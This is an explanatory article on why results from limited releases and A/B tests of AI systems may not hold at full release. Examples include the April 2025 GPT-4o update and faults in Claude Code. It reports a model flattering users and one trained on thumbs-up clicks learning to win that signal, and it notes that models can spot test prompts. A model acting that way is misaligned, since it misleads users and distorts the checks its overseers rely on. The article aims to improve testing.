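# Judging whether results from beta tests and A/B experiments hold when an AI system is fully released

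## What a limited release tests and what full release changes

Developers of AI systems usually let a restricted group use a new model first, then widen access if the results look acceptable. A limited release is any use by a restricted group before general access, whether the group is the company's own staff, a few dozen business customers or one per cent of a chatbot's users. In a full release, only the system's ordinary terms restrict who can use it. For example, Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to selected cybersecurity defenders in late October 2026 and, from 10 November, to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026).

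The developer hopes to learn from the small group of users in a limited release how the model will behave with the larger group at full release. A finding transfers if it is also true at full release. The users and conversations in the limited release are the test population, and those expected at full release are the target population. Differences between the two populations cause most of the difficulty in judging whether a finding transfers.

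### The checks, in order

The usual first check is an offline evaluation, a test on a fixed set of prompts or tasks with no live users. Staff write the prompts or pick them from past conversations, then run the model on them. A grader, either a person or a model, labels whether each reply shows a given behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the company's evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It also describes separate safety evaluations, which could block a launch and dealt mostly with malicious users. Offline evaluations are easy to repeat, and staff can test two versions of a model on the same prompts.

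Internal use comes next. Employees talk to the model and give it real work, which involves long tasks, real files and live tools that a fixed prompt set leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model had to pass alignment evaluations before any internal use, then went through a period of restricted use, and only then became widely available to staff as a coding agent. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate sections on informal reports from pilot use and on monitoring of internal deployment. Employees are unusual users because they know the product well and many of them write software for a living.

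Early access and beta tests bring in outside testers, who may be volunteers or customers the developer has picked. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access program, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Customers with early access to Claude Fable 5 ran their own tests, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model. The developer receives opinions, bug reports and usage logs, but it usually lacks a comparison group, because every tester has the new model and judges it against a memory of the old one.

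An A/B test supplies that comparison by randomly giving some users the new version and others the old one. The participants are ordinary users, most of whom never applied to test anything. OpenAI described running such tests on a small number of users after a model had passed its safety checks, and looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

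The last check is the staged rollout, in which the developer opens access in steps, by percentage of users, subscription plan or country. Its early stages are still a limited release. A rollout to a random five per cent of users also serves as an A/B test, but a rollout to one subscription plan does not, because any difference between those users and the rest may come from the kind of person who buys the plan. Companies merge, reorder and skip these checks, so anyone judging a result has to ask which of them produced it.

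### Prevalence and effect

People who read test results often confuse how common a behaviour is with whether the new version does better than the old one. A behaviour's prevalence is the share of conversations or replies in which it occurs. An effect is the difference in an outcome caused by giving users the new version instead of the old one.

The difference between two versions and the rate of a behaviour can't substitute for each other. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 replies contain an invented citation under both the old version and the new. The effect is zero, so an A/B report of "no regression" would be accurate, but a service that sends ten million replies a day would still send 30,000 with invented citations. This is common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study of OpenAI's own traffic, found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved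 about as often as GPT-5.2 in many of the categories they tracked. A new version may also triple the rate of a behaviour that remains very rare.

A prevalence also needs a stated unit, because counting replies and counting conversations can give different figures from the same logs. If 1 reply in 1,000 shows a behaviour and every conversation has ten replies, the share of conversations affected could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every reply in the affected conversations shows it, to 1%, if no conversation has more than one such reply.

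Offline evaluations seldom measure how common a behaviour is in real use, because developers deliberately fill them with hard cases. OpenAI built one of its main safety sets for GPT-6 Astra around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues add that prompt sets cover too few of the things people do, and that models can often identify them as tests. A higher score on hard prompts also does not measure the effect on users, who mostly send other prompts. An A/B test measures the effect on whatever outcome the developer records. If graders label a random sample of replies from each group, the developer can also estimate how common a behaviour is.

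### What randomisation settles

Random assignment works because chance alone decides who gets which version. With enough users, the two groups are alike, on average, in age, patience, profession and every other trait, including those nobody has recorded. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would produce, the version caused the difference.

Random assignment supports conclusions only about the users who were assigned. Those users may have entered the test because they were invited, had a subscription, or opened the app during the week of the test. If all of them are programmers, the experiment gives a sound estimate of the effect only for programmers.

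Social scientists distinguish internal from external validity, terms that Donald Campbell introduced in 1957, according to Bit by Bit's *Further commentary*. Gunzinger's *Threats to validity* defines internal validity as a study's ability to measure the causal effect within the population it studied. External validity, as Campbell and Julian Stanley define it, concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which an effect generalises. Analytics Toolkit's *Representative samples and generalizability of A/B testing results* applies their definition to online experiments. For an AI model, the populations are the users, the setting is the product around the model, the treatment is the exact version, and the measurement is the way graders score it.

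Microsoft's *External Validity of Online Experiments* (2024) gives the example of a website change that raises revenue by 5% among Norwegian users. Most analysts would want a new experiment before promising the same increase in Korea, but the paper points out that they routinely apply their results to future users, another population they have never tested. Wang, Han and Huang's *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (2025) warns that the mix of participants can also shift during a test as people enrol over days or weeks, which matters most in tests as short as the usual A/B test.

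### The overall rate as a weighted average

A little arithmetic makes the gap between test and release easier to inspect. Divide all conversations into strata, subgroups to analyse separately, such as programming or personal advice. Each conversation must fall into exactly one stratum. Then

overall rate = sum over strata of (share of stratum × rate within stratum)

or, with w for a share and r for a rate, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ. This is an identity. It holds for any model and any users, with no statistical assumption, so if R differs between the test and full release, some share or some rate must have changed.

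The invented figures below show how much the shares alone can change the results. The behaviour is giving confident but wrong advice, and the last two columns count cases per 1,000 conversations.

| Stratum | Share in test | Share at full release | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 70% | 30% | 4 | 1 |
| Personal advice | 10% | 40% | 10 | 20 |
| Everything else | 20% | 30% | 5 | 5 |

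In the test, the new version's overall rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.7 per 1,000, against 4.8 for the old version, so the team correctly reports an improvement. At full release, the same rates with the new shares give 9.8 for the new version and 6.7 for the old. The new version's prevalence has grown by a factor of 2.6 and the effect has changed sign, although the model behaves the same in every stratum.

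With w and r for the test and w′ and r′ for full release, the change in the overall rate splits into two sums:

R′ − R = Σ (w′ − w) × r + Σ w′ × (r′ − r)

The first sum is the part due to shares, and the second is the part due to rates. In the example, the first sum is 6.1 and the second is zero.

The same weighting works for an effect if r stands for the difference between the new and old versions within a stratum. Each stratum must then make up the same share of use for both versions. Randomisation ensures this at the start, but a version that is better at programming may soon attract more programming requests. It is therefore safer to define strata by what the user brings to the conversation than by what the conversation turns out to be about.

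### What can change at full release

Each stratum's share can change for many reasons. Williams and colleagues mention new applications, world events, new third-party tools and the seasons, and OpenAI said in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. If only the shares change and the developer can estimate the new ones, the developer can correct the test result by reweighting it so that each stratum counts in proportion to its share of the target population. This correction relies on assumptions that need checking case by case.

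Rates within a stratum can also change, because a label such as "personal advice" covers very different conversations. The same stratum includes conversations with a beta tester who invents a marital quarrel to see what the model will do and with a person who is having a real one. Finer strata help until each has too few conversations to measure its rate.

Changes to the software around the model can also change the rates. A deployed system includes hidden instructions, filters, memory, search and other tools, and developers adjust these, or the model itself, right up to launch. Keverenge reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that OpenAI made substantial changes to GPT-6.2 in the final three to four days before launch, which some early reviewers probably missed. When Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its later behaviour, the largest errors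 came mainly from mismatches between their test software and the live product, and much less from changes in the conversations.

People's responses to a change can shift as they get used to it. A response that fades with use is called a novelty effect. People also sometimes dislike a change for a week and then settle into it. A seven-day test records only first reactions, but people may use the system for months after full release.

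People also respond to how others use the system, which can cause interference, meaning that one user's outcome depends on which version other users have. For example, a phrasing that gets around a safeguard may stay with the tester who found it during a limited release, but may spread through a forum to thousands of people once they all have the model.

Unlike all of these, the number of conversations is not a term in the identity. With more conversations, a behaviour occurs more times even though its rate stays the same. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations will probably not appear in a test of 100,000, but will appear about a thousand times in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore separate scale from any change in the kind of request: a model can look safe in a small beta test and later fail on requests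 of the same kind because there are so many more of them.

### Failures of transfer and failures of measurement

Surprises after full release usually come from either a failure of transfer, where a finding that was true in the test no longer holds, or a failure of measurement, where nobody looked for the behaviour during the test.

Results can fail to transfer without any dramatic change in the users. Microsoft's experimenters took the results from a month of online experiments that were statistically significant after seven days, and recalculated each with 14 days of data from the same experiment. The new estimate fell outside the first week's 95% confidence interval 9% of the time. For a simple average, with equal data in both weeks and nothing else changing, that should happen about 0.56% of the time, because the 14-day estimate includes the first week's data. Most of the results did hold,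 and these were general product metrics, so the 9% is not a forecast of how a chatbot will behave.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the standard example of a measurement failure. It did well in an A/B test that had no adequate measure of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. In the *Validity* section of *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik expects a loose match between what researchers care about and what they record to be a bigger problem in digital experiments, where the outcomes often come from data systems that a company already runs. A developer may already have thumbs-up ratings, but it is much harder to record whether a reply was good for the person who liked it. Adding a grader for a behaviour helps little if the grader misses most instances of it.

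Recorded conversations from the limited release, if the developer has kept them, can often show which failure has occurred. Graders label a random sample of them for the behaviour that surfaced later. If they find it at about the later rate, the problem was present in the test but nobody counted it. If they find much less of it, either a stratum's share or the rate within a stratum has changed, and comparing the strata one by one will show which. A failure of measurement calls for a new measure, because enrolling ten times as many users without one would only make the old measure's estimate more precise. A failure of transfer calls for different users, a longer test, the final software or a correction to the strata's weights. If a stratum had no conversations in the test, reweighting cannot help because there is no rate to multiply, so the developer has to find some of those users before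 release.

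## Choosing what to measure, and what the GPT-4o test of April 2025 missed

In April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the service's default model. OpenAI learned within three days that the new version was far too sycophantic, and withdrew it. The company published a short note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the week of the withdrawal. Its longer post of 2 May lists its evaluations and explains how the update passed its checks.

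### How the update passed

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

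The GPT-4o update went through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by in-house experts (which staff called "vibe checks") and an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstructed the A/B test for The New York Times from interviews with current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and gave users the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The winning version, which staff came to call HH, produced replies that users preferred, and users were more likely to return to it daily.

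OpenAI says that some of the experts found the model slightly off but worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody had made an explicit part of the hands-on tests. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, people inside the company had already identified the behaviour. OpenAI's launch process still had no test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers had to choose between the experts' impressions and the good metrics, and they launched the model.

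The dates come from OpenAI, except the 29 April entry, which comes from a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that Fortune reported.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changes the model's hidden instructions late at night to reduce the flattery |
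| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | Altman says the rollback is complete for free users, with paying users to follow |

The company went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. That version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had described as too sycophantic.

OpenAI promised that behaviour problems, such as hallucination, deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or a tester's impression. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and announce even subtle updates. In some cases, it would add an "alpha" phase that users could opt into to give feedback before launch. These volunteers can describe a problem that nobody has thought to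 measure, but their feedback is poor evidence of how common it is, because people who choose to take part may not represent all users.

### Whether a larger or longer test would have caught it

Suppose users see two replies side by side 10,000 times and choose the new version's reply 53% of the time. The standard error is √(0.53 × 0.47 / 10,000), or about half a percentage point. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 52% to 54%, so users almost certainly prefer the new version. A million comparisons would narrow the interval to between 52.9% and 53.1%, but the team still wouldn't know why users prefer it.

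Different models could produce the same 53% win rate. For example, the two replies might be equally good in 80% of comparisons, where users split evenly, while in the other 20% the new version's reply is more accurate and wins 65% of the time. The total is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65% = 53%. It would be the same if the new version's reply were more flattering in that 20% instead of more accurate. Someone has to read the replies to tell the two cases apart. If sycophantic replies had risen from 5% to 10% of all replies, reading a sample of 500 from each group would probably have revealed the increase, because the expected difference is 5 points with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points.

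Running the test for three more months with the same measures might have made HH look even better. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may tire of flattery after a month, and ratings would then fall. But HH had also won on daily return. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that the shift to training on user feedback, which helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, also significantly raised the number of daily users, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump. A longer test would have been more useful for detecting harms that build up with use, such as dependence, provided that someone measured them.

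OpenAI's mistake was mostly in what it measured. Users complained about the flattery within two days of release, so it didn't take long use to appear and was very probably present in the A/B conversations too. If OpenAI drew its test users at random from everyone on ChatGPT, their mix of requests would have been close to the mix at release, so there would be little reason for the results to change. Users may even have still liked the new version on average after launch. The most vocal users hated it, but complaints on social media don't give an average, and OpenAI's accounts include no approval figures from after the launch. Grading the stored test conversations for sycophancy would settle whether the flattery was present during the test, but neither account gives such a count.

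The choice of measure also made the test circular, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up clicks and then judged it partly by them. A model that has learned to get those clicks will do well on such a test whether its answers are correct or just agreeable.

### The primary metric

The primary metric of an A/B test is the outcome used to decide whether the new version wins. Teams name it in advance so that they can't search through dozens of outcomes afterwards for a favourable one. For a consumer chatbot, it is often a measure of approval, such as thumbs-up clicks, or of engagement (how much people use the product).

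Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta used engagement to develop 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a typical A/B test, 10% of traffic went to the new version and 10% to the current one, and the team measured use over seven days. It had two main metrics:

breadth = average, over all users in the group, of (periods with any use ÷ periods in the window)

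depth = total use by the group ÷ number of users with any use

If the periods are days, a person who chats on three days out of seven counts as 3/7 in the breadth average, and a person who never chats counts as zero. The depth average leaves out people who never chat. The team reports each metric as a percentage change from the control group. Seven of the eight versions it deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

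Depth can mislead on its own because the new version may change who counts as a user. Suppose each group has 100 people. In the control group, 50 of them chat and send 1,000 messages in total, so depth is 20 messages per user. The new version puts off ten light users who would have sent five messages each, and changes nothing else. Now 40 people send 950 messages and depth is 23.75, an increase of almost 19%, although nobody has sent more messages. The problem would show up as a fall in breadth and as a drop in messages per assigned person from 10 to 9.5.

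Meta's team also saw the harm in judging a model by the score it was trained to raise. The team trained its twelfth version against a reward model, which predicts the replies that people will prefer. The reward model scored the new version higher 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, an unusually high figure, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. In the A/B test, breadth barely moved and depth fell by 2.9%. The test revealed the problem because it measured something other than the reward model's score. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

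Engagement metrics can't show whether a conversation did the user any good. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. Some of that rise could be flattery, and none of the main reply metrics they list would distinguish flattery from a real improvement.

### Guardrail metrics and direct grading

A guardrail metric is an outcome that must not get worse, however well the new version does on the primary metric. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used two guardrails at Slingshot AI, whose chatbot Ash offers mental-health support. They tested new system prompts, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's message, in eight rounds of about 48 hours each. The primary metric was the share of users who came back the next day. For the guardrails, an automated grader counted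 unsafe and sycophantic replies, and a prompt that did worse on either count could not win. In the fourth round, the team rejected a prompt labelled "Conversational brevity" even though its retention was acceptable, because 13.78% of its replies were sycophantic, against 2.72% for the prompt then in use.

A guardrail needs a limit and enough data to test it. "No statistically significant worsening" is a weak rule because a small test can easily miss a real worsening. With 1,000 graded replies from each group, a rise in sycophancy from 2.7% to 4% would go undetected more often than not. It is safer to set a limit, such as half a percentage point, and pass the new version only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below it. At a rate of 2.7%, 10,000 replies from each group give a margin of error of about 0.45 points for the increase, so a version with the same measured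 rate as the old one would just pass. These figures assume one reply per user, since replies to the same person tend to be alike.

The old version may itself be bad. GG was sycophantic, so an equally sycophantic successor would have passed any guardrail that only compared the two. A fixed limit on how many replies can be sycophantic, such as 3%, would prevent this.

Both kinds of limit depend on grading replies directly, which OpenAI began doing for sycophancy with its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a random sample of replies in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The score on prepared prompts fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052, so the offline evaluation and real use roughly agreed. The A/B figures are relative changes, and the card does not report how common sycophancy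 was in real use.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If a developer uses the same grader for training and testing, the test is circular again, because the model may have learned what the grader fails to detect. A sample labelled by people would check for this.

Graders also need a definition they can apply. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) defines a chatbot as sycophantic if it gives more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. The paper also measures flattery on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral. The first definition can misclassify fair answers, because some plans deserve more support than criticism. A team can allow for this by asking the model the same question twice, from users who lean opposite ways, and checking whether the balance of reasons shifts to match each user's leaning.

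### Expert judgement with a veto

Graders count only what they have been told to look for, but an expert who talks to the model may notice a change that no one has named yet. Jessica, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, doubts that such judgements are stable or indicate much about an update's risk, because people's sense of what is appropriate shifts as they learn what models can do. If one tester's bad feeling could permanently block a launch, a developer would probably lose some good updates.

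Testers' objections work better as a reason to delay a release than as a veto. Testers read pairs of replies without knowing which version produced which, and write down their objections before seeing the A/B results. If several of them object to the same version and can point to examples, the team names the behaviour, grades a few hundred replies from each group, and then decides. This would probably have delayed OpenAI's April 2025 release by a few days.

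### Whether repeated A/B tests select for retention

A company that tests every update and keeps only those that bring more people back is doing something close to selective breeding. An update meant to change one behaviour usually changes others at least slightly. For example, Ash's brevity prompt made the chatbot five times as sycophantic. Over many rounds, the model accumulates whatever behaviours raise retention, whether or not anyone intended them. Making a model more useful raises retention, but it is hard. It may be easier to have the model agree with people, or end each reply with a question that keeps them talking.

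The pressure from any one test is slight, because a yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit of information and much of that can be noise. It still added up over the eight rounds that Zhu and colleagues ran, although only two rounds gave a clear winner on their own. Multiplying the measured gains together gives a 29.4% rise in next-day retention, but this overstates the benefit, because the prompt with the highest score in a round was usually helped by luck. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by moving each result towards the average of all the prompts tried, moving the noisiest results the most. The corrected gain was 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

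Retention can also rise for bad reasons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long OpenAI and MIT study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Both findings are correlations, and the explanation may be that lonely or absorbed people talk more. GPT-4o is the clearest case of a harmful trait that did well on retention, but the trait came from training directly on users' clicks, and the A/B test only failed to catch it.

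Developers who rely on user preference reply that it is real evidence, often of things no grader looks for. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it cares less about time spent than about whether people did what they came for, and treats their return as a sign of usefulness. Honesty can also raise retention. One of Ash's two clear winners was a prompt labelled "Honest over agreeable", which increased next-day return by 5.1% before the correction for luck. At Meta, needless refusals of real users' requests fell from over 20% to under 5% across the versions that raised engagement.

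The reply is right about behaviours that have a guardrail. Selection still favours anything else that brings people back, so a developer who uses retention to decide which versions to release has to keep adding measures as testers and users report new problems. Guardrails that compare each version only with the last one allow slow drift. If each round may add half a point, eight rounds may add four. A fixed ceiling prevents this. At Slingshot, sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7% of replies for all eight rounds.

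## Checking that the tested system is the one released

A well-chosen measure is of little use if the developer applies it to software that the public never receives. Users interact with a model combined with its system prompt, memory, tools, filters, default settings, cache (a store of work already done on earlier text) and hardware. A test result applies to the whole combination that was tested.

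Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much a system prompt can affect test results. Anthropic simulated long conversations about suicide and self-harm and graded whether the model responded appropriately throughout. Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations through the API, the interface developers use to build their own products, without a system prompt, and in 96% on claude.ai with Anthropic's prompt. The gap is too large for the margins of error, 14 and 6 points, to explain. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 74% without a prompt and 82% on claude.ai, so a team that compared the models without prompts would have picked the one that does worse on claude.ai. A prompt doesn't always help. In simulated conversations about child safety, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92% without one and 85% on claude.ai.

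Filters can even change which model answers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra filters for topics such as biology and cybersecurity. When a filter blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. API developers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones, and at 56% when blocked questions counted as wrong. The 93% applies to the apps, or to an API setup with the same fallback, and the 56% applies to the API without a fallback.

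Anthropic ran its main alignment tests on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for conversations that no filter interrupts. But Anthropic also ran about 440 automated investigations with the filters on, all of which tried to elicit misuse, and requests went to Opus 4.8 in more than half of the conversations.

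Outside testers may not notice a component of the system. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Claude Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that weakened some answers about building advanced AI without notifying users. A paragraph in the 319-page system card disclosed the safeguard. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, and agreed to make it visible after researchers objected.

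### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. The model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers, and at high effort some users waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic judged the loss worth the extra speed, but users disagreed. The company explained the change inside the product and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. Anthropic reversed the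 change on 7 April. An A/B test of the two defaults could have measured how much users minded, unlike an evaluation of coding ability.

The caching bug, which lasted from 26 March to 10 April, was much harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to it. It also caches recent text to make the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached text is gone and the servers must process the whole conversation again. Anthropic wanted to make this cheaper by deleting old reasoning once, when the user came back, but the new code deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. The model was left with only its latest block of reasoning, without the reasons for its earlier actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

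The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that opened a new session each time could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One tested message queuing and ran only on the company's internal servers. The other changed how the program displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

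Anthropic calls these idle sessions a corner case, but Willison (2026), a programmer who had 11 of them open at the time, estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. One heavy user's estimate doesn't show how common this is, though a developer can measure that from its logs. The tests left out resumed sessions, so reweighting their results could not have revealed the problem.

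On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt instructing the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. While investigating complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. A single bad result among many evaluations can be luck, but luck is less likely when two models show the same drop.

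With a small test suite, a team can easily miss a drop of this size. Suppose the model solves 70% of coding tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. With 500 tasks for each prompt, the standard error of the difference is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 500), or 2.9 points, which is about as large as the drop itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 3,800 tasks for each prompt. It could use fewer if it tested both prompts on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty would cancel out.

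The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like random variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the delay partly to staff using different builds (compiled versions) from the public. It also describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted towards editing code straight away instead of researching it first. A developer could track that pattern in its own logs without asking for opinions.

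### What Anthropic changed, and what that would have caught

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. For every change to the system prompt, it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model. It will also keep testing the effect of individual lines and limit model-specific lines to the model they were written for. Changes that might trade intelligence for something else will get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave the reviewer the relevant code repositories, it found the caching bug using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6.

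The new rules for prompts would probably have caught the length limit. Using the public build would not have been enough to catch the caching bug, because the display change hid it there too. Someone would also have had to resume an old session in a configuration where the bug was visible.

OpenAI had gone further six months earlier, after similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that OpenAI moved all internal use to the same setup as its customers' and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on or off. The investigation still missed a fault that had shipped on 1 October 2025. Fitch reported it in January 2026 in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, according to which the fault appeared only in release builds. It also required particular settings on the user's computer, so an employee using a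 release build could still have missed it.

### Faults that reach only some requests

A system can also differ from one request to the next. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the servers that ran Claude in August and September 2025. From 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers set up for much longer texts, and the replies were worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across servers sent more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

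Two more faults began in late August. A configuration error sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A compiler fault could make the model drop the most probable next word, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. An older workaround had hidden this fault until Anthropic removed the workaround.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and spot checks and had first tried changes on small "canary" groups. Its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

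A fault that affects few requests also takes a large sample to detect. Suppose 5% of replies are normally bad, but 25% of those from the wrong servers are bad. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate of bad replies rises from 5% to 5.16%. A team comparing replies from before and after the fault began would have to grade about 300,000 from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, the overall rate would be 8.2%, and the team would need to grade about 950 replies from each period.

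A small canary group may not encounter the fault. If each of 1,000 requests independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, the chance that none is misrouted is 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. But Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually did too. If the 1,000 requests came from 50 people who each stayed on one server, the chance that none was misrouted would be 0.992⁵⁰, or about 67%.

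A fault that affects few requests can still affect a large share of users, because people who use a product for weeks have many chances to encounter it. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, described a routing fault as affecting a small percentage of requests, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

Testing each server type separately needs far fewer replies. With the same invented rates, about 50 requests to the long-text servers and 50 to the ordinary ones would usually reveal the difference. But the tester would have to think of sending short requests to servers meant for long ones, a combination nobody had intended. After these faults, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. OpenAI's Codex team linked each complaint to the hardware that had handled the request and evaluated every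 hardware type, then removed some older machines that did slightly worse.

### A procedure for matching test and release

The team first lists every component that can affect a reply and records its version in the limited release and at full release. An invented record might look like this:

| Component | Limited release | Full release | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Version 12 | Version 12 | None |
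| System prompt | Revision 40 | Revision 43 | Rerun all evaluations, then remove the new lines one at a time |
| Default effort | High | Medium | Repeat the tests at medium |
| Memory | Off | On | Test accounts with weeks of stored memories |
| Tools | Search | Search and email | Write new tests for email |
| Conversation history | Keeps all reasoning | Deletes some after an hour | Test resumed sessions |
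| Filters | Off | On, with a fallback model | Grade whatever reply the user receives |
| Servers | One type | Three types | Send the same prompts to each |

Seven components differ here, giving 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. Testing them all is rarely practical, so the team tests the exact combination it will release. If the results are worse than before, it restores the old components one at a time to find the cause. Testing each change only on its own is risky because changes can interact. Anthropic's length limit, for example, caused problems in combination with other changes to the prompt.

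Written records can be wrong, so the team should also send a few hundred identical requests through both builds and compare the full text that reaches the model. Tibo's team compared this text across several months of versions of the Responses API, which turns requests into model input, and found two extra newline characters that turned out to be harmless. The check is also worth repeating after the team reverses a change. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user still found the length instructions in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

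Staff then use the exact public build for their ordinary work, with public default settings and no internal experiments. Some will need other builds to try new features, and the team should keep reports from those builds separate. The team should test again after every later change to a component, including changes that seem to affect only speed or cost, as the caching change did. A short fixed set of tasks may be enough for small changes, but a new prompt or default setting needs the full set.

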